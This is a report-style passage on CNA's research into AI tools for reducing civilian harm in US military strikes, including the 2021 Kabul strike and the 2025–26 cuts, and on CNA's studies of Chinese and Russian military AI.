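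The last alert would notify the operator or higher command when software recognized a protected symbol, such as the red cross or red crescent. Lewis and Ilachinski say this is probably the most straightforward idea and note that the Australian military had already tested it in field experiments. People miss these symbols partly because infrared cameras make colors hard to distinguish, and software using the same images would have the same difficulty. It could also miss a faded symbol, and many hospitals don't display one. Even a correct alert would not settle whether a site is legally protected, because a site can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse the symbol.

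None of the four would do much to reduce misperception. The girls cutting grass in Kunar had not displayed a symbol, been swapped for someone else or recently entered the area. Better knowledge of civilian life and more time to check might have helped, but these broader measures are harder to build and test.

### The Kabul strike

Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to the drone strike of August 29, 2021, in Kabul. US forces believed they were attacking a suicide bomber's car, but the driver worked for an aid organization. The strike killed seven children and three men. Lewis and Ilachinski conclude that this happened because the operators misread the driver's appearance and behavior and did not notice the other civilians.

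They suggest that an alert about people entering the area, perhaps with an automatic pause, could have given the operators time to look again. They also propose recording visits to places that make a person less suspicious, such as the driver's stop at his organization's office that day. The military counts visits to suspected enemy sites against a person, but it had no similar process for counting visits to civilian sites in a person's favor.

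The authors wrote before the military had finished its investigation, and the investigation's findings strengthened the case for the first alert. According to CBS News, video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. An attack on US forces three days earlier had put the operators on high alert. He also recommended a review of how strike teams check for civilians.

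An alert might therefore have stopped the launch, if the software could have detected the child in live video without the investigators' advantage of knowing what to look for. But the operators might then have waited for the child to leave and killed the driver. Only better information about him could have corrected the first mistake, and people affected by confirmation bias may dismiss such information or even find it suspicious.

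The organization was registered with the US Agency for International Development (USAID), so part of the US government already knew of it. CNA's 2023 summary described a system USAID was developing to send the locations of aid groups and other civilian sites directly to military systems. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

### Faster targeting

One objection is that militaries want AI mainly to find more targets faster. The best-known evidence comes from Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as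 a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, Lavender removed the pause that Lewis and Ilachinski wanted AI to create.

The two authors largely concede the point about motives, writing that they saw no militaries seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians and that what remains is "a matter of will". Militaries bought even precision weapons, which they often present as protecting civilians, to hit targets more effectively, and these weapons don't help when the target itself is a mistake. Technology is probably the smaller obstacle. The alert for people entering the target area would use the kind of object recognition that DOD already had in Project Maven, which it started in 2017 to analyze drone video.

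CNA argues that protecting civilians also helps armed forces win. A strike on the wrong target leaves the enemy unharmed and can create new grievances. CNA says its operational data show that forces can reduce civilian harm and become more effective at the same time. This gives commanders a reason to want AI tools that reduce civilian harm, but a commander who is judged by the number of targets hit may not be persuaded.

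DOD has since tried some related tools. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 to help commands reduce civilian harm, developed a map layer showing civilian surroundings in the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-enabled targeting and planning software. It also built a prototype AI assistant to analyze information about civilians. In a trial during an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

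That figure measures speed. The center did not publish the times, an error rate or any estimate of harm avoided. Staff could use the saved time to check targets more carefully or approve more of them, and the center expected the assistant to improve "targeting and operational decisions". Neither tool is one of CNA's four alerts.

### CNA's influence on policy

President Obama's executive order of July 1, 2016, required DOD to investigate civilian casualties, consider information from all relevant sources and take steps to prevent more. Lewis and Ilachinski write that CNA helped draft two sections, while CNA's biography of Lewis credits him with the whole order. The order names no drafters, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. It does include monitoring trends in civilian harm and responding to them, a practice CNA had used in Afghanistan.

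CNA's part in the next major study is much better documented. In its defense law for fiscal year 2020, Congress required an FFRDC to assess how DOD handles civilian casualties. DOD chose the RAND Corporation, another nonprofit research organization, which worked with CNA. Lewis was one of the study's six authors. The team interviewed more than 80 people and examined casualty reports, investigations and strike data.

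McNerney and colleagues found that officials often rejected reports of civilian casualties without asking outsiders enough questions, and demanded stronger proof than DOD's stated standard required. Investigators usually treated each case separately, and the people involved often never saw the results. These findings confirm that DOD missed much of what it could have learned. They also give reason for caution about CNA's own research, which relies partly on the same incomplete records.

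On August 25, 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin released a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to fix these problems. It called for the civilian protection center, a common database and teams to challenge assumptions about targets. The Lieber Institute's *An Improved Approach to Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2022) explains that the plan treated misidentification, including misperception and misassociation, as a common cause of harm. The plan also called for using technology such as machine learning to improve weapons and surveillance.

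CNA's casualty research very probably influenced this plan. The Government Accountability Office found that nine studies had been fundamental to it, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). RAND and the Joint Staff published some of those studies, and Lewis had written for both organizations. CNA published none of the nine, so they do not include its AI report, which came out six months before the plan. The plan's reference to machine learning is too general to show that anyone adopted the four alerts.

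Most of this research came from counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, where analysts can study strikes one at a time. McNerney and colleagues found that commands preparing for war against a major power were not ready to deal with civilian harm. In 2024, CNA published a report on large-scale war, and in early 2025 it helped the civilian protection center run a classified wargame on the subject for the US Indo-Pacific Command. A separate study for the center, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded that such a war might require estimating overall harm instead of reviewing every incident. Without those reviews, CNA would lose much of the detail it uses to find the causes of civilian harm.

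### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, around 200 people across DOD were working to reduce civilian harm, according to ProPublica. The inspector general found that DOD had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives by February and partly completed the other four, despite slow hiring and poor oversight. That month, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials told staff in March that the center and the related policy office would close.

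The center survived because federal law requires it, but it shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September. In its annual report, DOD called this a reduction of about two thirds, but by its own numbers it was more than three quarters. The Army stopped funding the database, which had been due to start on October 1. None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the end of fiscal year 2025, though the Joint Staff said one had been finished. As of April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals.

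The inspector general warned that DOD might be unable to comply with its civilian harm policy, which the law requires. Military officials told the inspectors that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

The loss of staff and data has since hampered investigations of civilian harm in the war with Iran. A US strike on a school in Minab in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported that the center's remaining staff could not investigate such cases, and that US Central Command had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one. In May, the head of the command said he knew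 of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions, while Airwars, a British monitoring group, had recorded hundreds of incidents. Without a credible count of harmful strikes, nobody can calculate the harm rate that CNA used in Afghanistan.

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the reversal contributed to more civilian casualties. This is plausible but as hard to prove as CNA's claim about the 20 percent fall, because the United States was also fighting a different and much more intense war. The Intercept does not attribute the Minab strike to AI.

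Lewis has also made the case for better data to other governments. In 2025, after a workshop with nearly 40 military and civilian experts, he and Bárbara Morais Figueiredo of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*. The report explains how countries could carry out a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons, which 88 states had endorsed by October 2025. Lewis and Morais Figueiredo want armed forces to record damage to services such as water, electricity and health care as well as deaths and injuries, and to use the data in planning and training. These records would cover slower forms of harm that a count of strikes and casualties leaves out.

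## Studies of artificial intelligence in the Chinese military

CNA's analysts study AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), mainly through what Chinese officers and military scholars publish. They lack the kind of records of real attacks that CNA uses to research civilian harm, because the PLA last fought a major war in 1979 and discloses little about its weapons. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) used Chinese military writing to work out what the PLA expects from AI. CNA's China division produced the study, with a contribution from Andrew Ilachinski of the AI center. The study lists no sponsor.

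### What the study read

On October 18, 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization". Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for this term and "intelligent warfare" in Chinese media from that day until December 1, 2020. They found 52 articles in six outlets linked to the Party, the government or the PLA, and labeled each by the themes it discussed. The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published 69 percent of them. Writers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute for military science, wrote more than a quarter of the articles.

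Articles like these are good evidence of which ideas Chinese officers discuss in public and where they disagree. They reveal little about what the PLA can do, because newspaper writers say little about technical problems and may know nothing of secret projects. The articles are not official doctrine, and some are plainly unreliable. One author, citing unnamed media reports, claims that Russia has a "zombie gun" and that the US military used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender.

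The study has flaws in its sourcing. Some of its sources on influencing an enemy's mind date from 2014 and early 2017, before the period it surveyed. It also reports that one writer wants people to control autonomous weapons at every stage of an engagement, but the footnote cites a 1998 book chapter about Chinese emigrants. The citation is almost certainly a mistake, but it leaves readers unable to check the strictest view of human control in the study.

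### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides modern warfare into three stages. In mechanized warfare, machines replaced human strength, and armies competed over the range, mobility and destructive power of their weapons. From the 1990s, "informatized" warfare emphasized networks that connect those weapons, and collecting information while denying it to the enemy. Intelligentized warfare, which CNA translates as "intelligent warfare", is the next stage, in which AI takes over work people used to do.

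In an informatized force, a radar's data might reach a distant missile crew within seconds, but the crew would still have to interpret the data and choose a target. In an intelligentized force, software might do both. PLA authors therefore expect AI to speed up the whole cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, whereas networks mainly sped up the delivery of information. Some of them write that decisions could then take milliseconds instead of seconds.

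Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare among PLA researchers, and most of the 52 articles don't define it. The researchers agree more about what it requires: data, algorithms and computing power. At least one of these is discussed in 31 of the articles.

Before CNA's work, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) had described PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), written at Japan's defense research institute, also found that PLA authors expected officers and AI to make decisions jointly. This agreement supports CNA's account of the debate, but it is not independent evidence of Chinese capabilities, because all three studies draw on Chinese writing about future war.

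### Swarms and the enemy's mind

The articles discuss swarms more than any other unmanned operation. In one version, a larger craft carries many small, cheap drones toward the target. Some scout at close range, others jam or deceive the defenders, and the rest attack together. The aim is to make the defenders use up expensive weapons on cheap drones. A ship that destroyed one drone with each of its 100 interceptors would still have to stop 900 drones from a swarm of 1,000 with its guns and jammers. One author imagines swarms of thousands and predicts that they will end up fighting wars of attrition. Others instead expect AI to let smaller units achieve what once took large numbers.

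A swarm also has to communicate, which gives defenders another way to stop it. One PLA author discusses a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones. The study dates the attack to December 2017, but Russia's defense ministry placed it in early January 2018. The author presents the episode as a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", but the Russians took control of simple drones rather than anyone's mind. It is better evidence that electronic defenses can defeat cheap drones, although drones that navigate by themselves would be harder to take over.

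The PLA uses the term cognitive warfare for operations to influence how an enemy perceives a situation and makes decisions. The term covers propaganda, faked sounds and images, and false data that lead an enemy's software or commanders to misjudge a battle. A few authors also include injecting thoughts into an opponent's brain by electrical signals. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA would probably put more effort into disinformation and into attacks on the data and computers behind an adversary's AI.

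### Obstacles that Chinese authors admit

PLA authors acknowledge that AI systems need electricity, networks and command centers, all of which an enemy can attack. Corrupted data or a good disguise can also mislead the systems. Two authors add that AI can solve only a narrow range of problems and can't respond to new situations. That claim is now as outdated as Lewis's similar assumption, though AI systems can still be unprepared for an enemy's new tactics.

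These are mostly general weaknesses of AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) gives a better picture of China's own difficulties. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers worried about the PLA's data collection and management, the quality of its sensors, and its weak testing standards. Many thought the PLA was behind the US military. They were writing for other Chinese specialists, so they had less reason to boast than newspaper writers, but Bresnick warns that many had no access to secret work and some may have censored themselves.

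The journals also cast doubt on one of CNA's findings. Several of the newspaper articles say AI will make it easier to strike first, and one calls the ability to do so the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a conflict, and suggested that the PLA might seek to strike first with autonomous systems. Bresnick, however, found Chinese experts who feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, or kill civilians and friendly troops. The lack of discussion about escalation in CNA's sample may therefore reflect newspapers' choices about what to print more than the PLA's views.

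The RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that AI could create new vulnerabilities for an enemy to exploit.

### Human control and the Shenzhen meeting

Most of the writers in CNA's study of 52 articles want people to remain in command. They argue that machines lack creativity, that war is still a conflict between people, and, following Marx and Mao, that people are the decisive factor in it. Teams of people and machines appear in 34 of the articles.

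There is much less agreement about what happens below the top level. One author wants commanders at every level to make decisions and issue orders personally, and writes that total machine autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others would have people handle targeting and assign missions, then let weapons scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. A minority expects the speed of war to push people out altogether, and one of them cites AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The study does not count how many articles take each position, so the size of the majority is unclear.

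Eleven articles raise ethical problems, including who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does harm. One author would hold the developer liable when an air defense system acts on its own, and the commander responsible when software only gives advice. Lewis, by contrast, placed responsibility on the person who decided to use the weapon.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China supported a ban only on "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, those that operate with no human control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that such a ban would permit the vast majority of autonomous weapons and do little to restrict their use, but they see some openness to dialogue in Chinese writers' ethical concerns.

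The two presidents have since joined that dialogue. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

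Bessent's two statements set different standards, one requiring human involvement in every military decision and the other only in major actions. The first would require different procedures for many existing air defense systems. The second would fit DOD's directive on autonomous weapons and what most of the Chinese authors CNA studied already wanted, which was for people to decide whether to fight and machines to do much of the fighting. Neither answers Lewis's question of which steps in the targeting process people must control.

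The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but quotes no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement was much narrower, but it specified which decision people must make.

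There are other reasons to doubt that the Shenzhen understanding will lead to binding rules. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Earlier that year, the United States and China had declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

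### What the PLA has tried to buy

Purchasing documents are a better guide to the PLA's plans than newspaper articles. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), another CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then reviewed many of them by hand and checked the Chinese originals.

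The requests support much of what CNA reported. The PLA wanted software to help commanders choose targets, predict political events and coordinate forces. It also asked for tools to create and detect deepfakes, which fits CNA's prediction about cognitive warfare. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a group would be far smaller than a swarm of thousands, but controlling it would be a practical step toward one.

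The two studies differ on AI as a remedy for weak officers. Party and army media have long complained about the "five incapables", a list of things some PLA officers can't do, such as judge a situation or make operational decisions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article proposing AI as a remedy, but Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weak officers. If so, the newspapers CNA studied left out an important motive. Using AI this way would also weaken human control in practice, because an officer who needs software to make up for poor judgment is badly placed to overrule it.

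A request does not show that a working system exists. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapon. The study does not include classified purchases. Probasco and colleagues also withhold references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check the findings.

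At a parade in September 2025, the PLA also displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can't show how well such machines choose their own actions or whether troops know how to use them. A report from the US Air Force's China institute, covered by FlightGlobal, warns against assuming that the PLA is integrating new drones as fast as it develops them. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that open sources are not enough to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI.

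The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes China's development of military AI as accelerating. But according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the department also judges that China is still working out the concepts and capabilities for intelligentized warfare. CNA's main conclusion from 2021, that the PLA was committed to AI but had not settled how to fight with it, has therefore held up well.

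### Use in Washington and later work

There is little public evidence that Congress or DOD used the China study, though DOD may have used it without saying so. Stokes (2024) cited it in a footnote to expert testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, but the citation doesn't show that the commission adopted the study's findings.

CNA followed the study with a biweekly newsletter, *The China AI and Autonomy Report*. The first issue, in November 2021, covered the Zhuhai Airshow and new Chinese rules on algorithms and data exports. Another newsletter, *PLA Update* (2023), covers the Chinese military more generally. CNA does not appear to have published another full study of Chinese military AI between 2024 and 2026, so its main public account predates the recent purchasing requests and the spread of large language models.

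### The Russia report

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett et al., 2021) surveyed Russian civilian and military AI, including the main institutions and trends. It had a clearer government customer than CNA's China study. Hildebrandt (2021), reviewing the report in a German journal, writes that CNA produced it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then DOD's main AI office. The team spent a year on the report and built it from biweekly newsletters. This gave it a wider base than the China study's 52 articles, with more about companies, funding and government programs. Its main finding was that Russia was not a leading source of AI innovation but prioritized investing in AI and exploiting it.

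The war in Ukraine has largely confirmed this. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022, and sanctions made advanced chips harder to get. Russia still found ways to use foreign technology. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a computer module from the American company Nvidia to find targets by itself. Russia also adopted a much simpler answer to jamming, having human pilots control drones through long fiber-optic cables. A country that is weak in AI research can therefore still become dangerous with drones, some of which need hardly any AI. CNA published a retrospective, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), seven months into the invasion, before either drone had become prominent.
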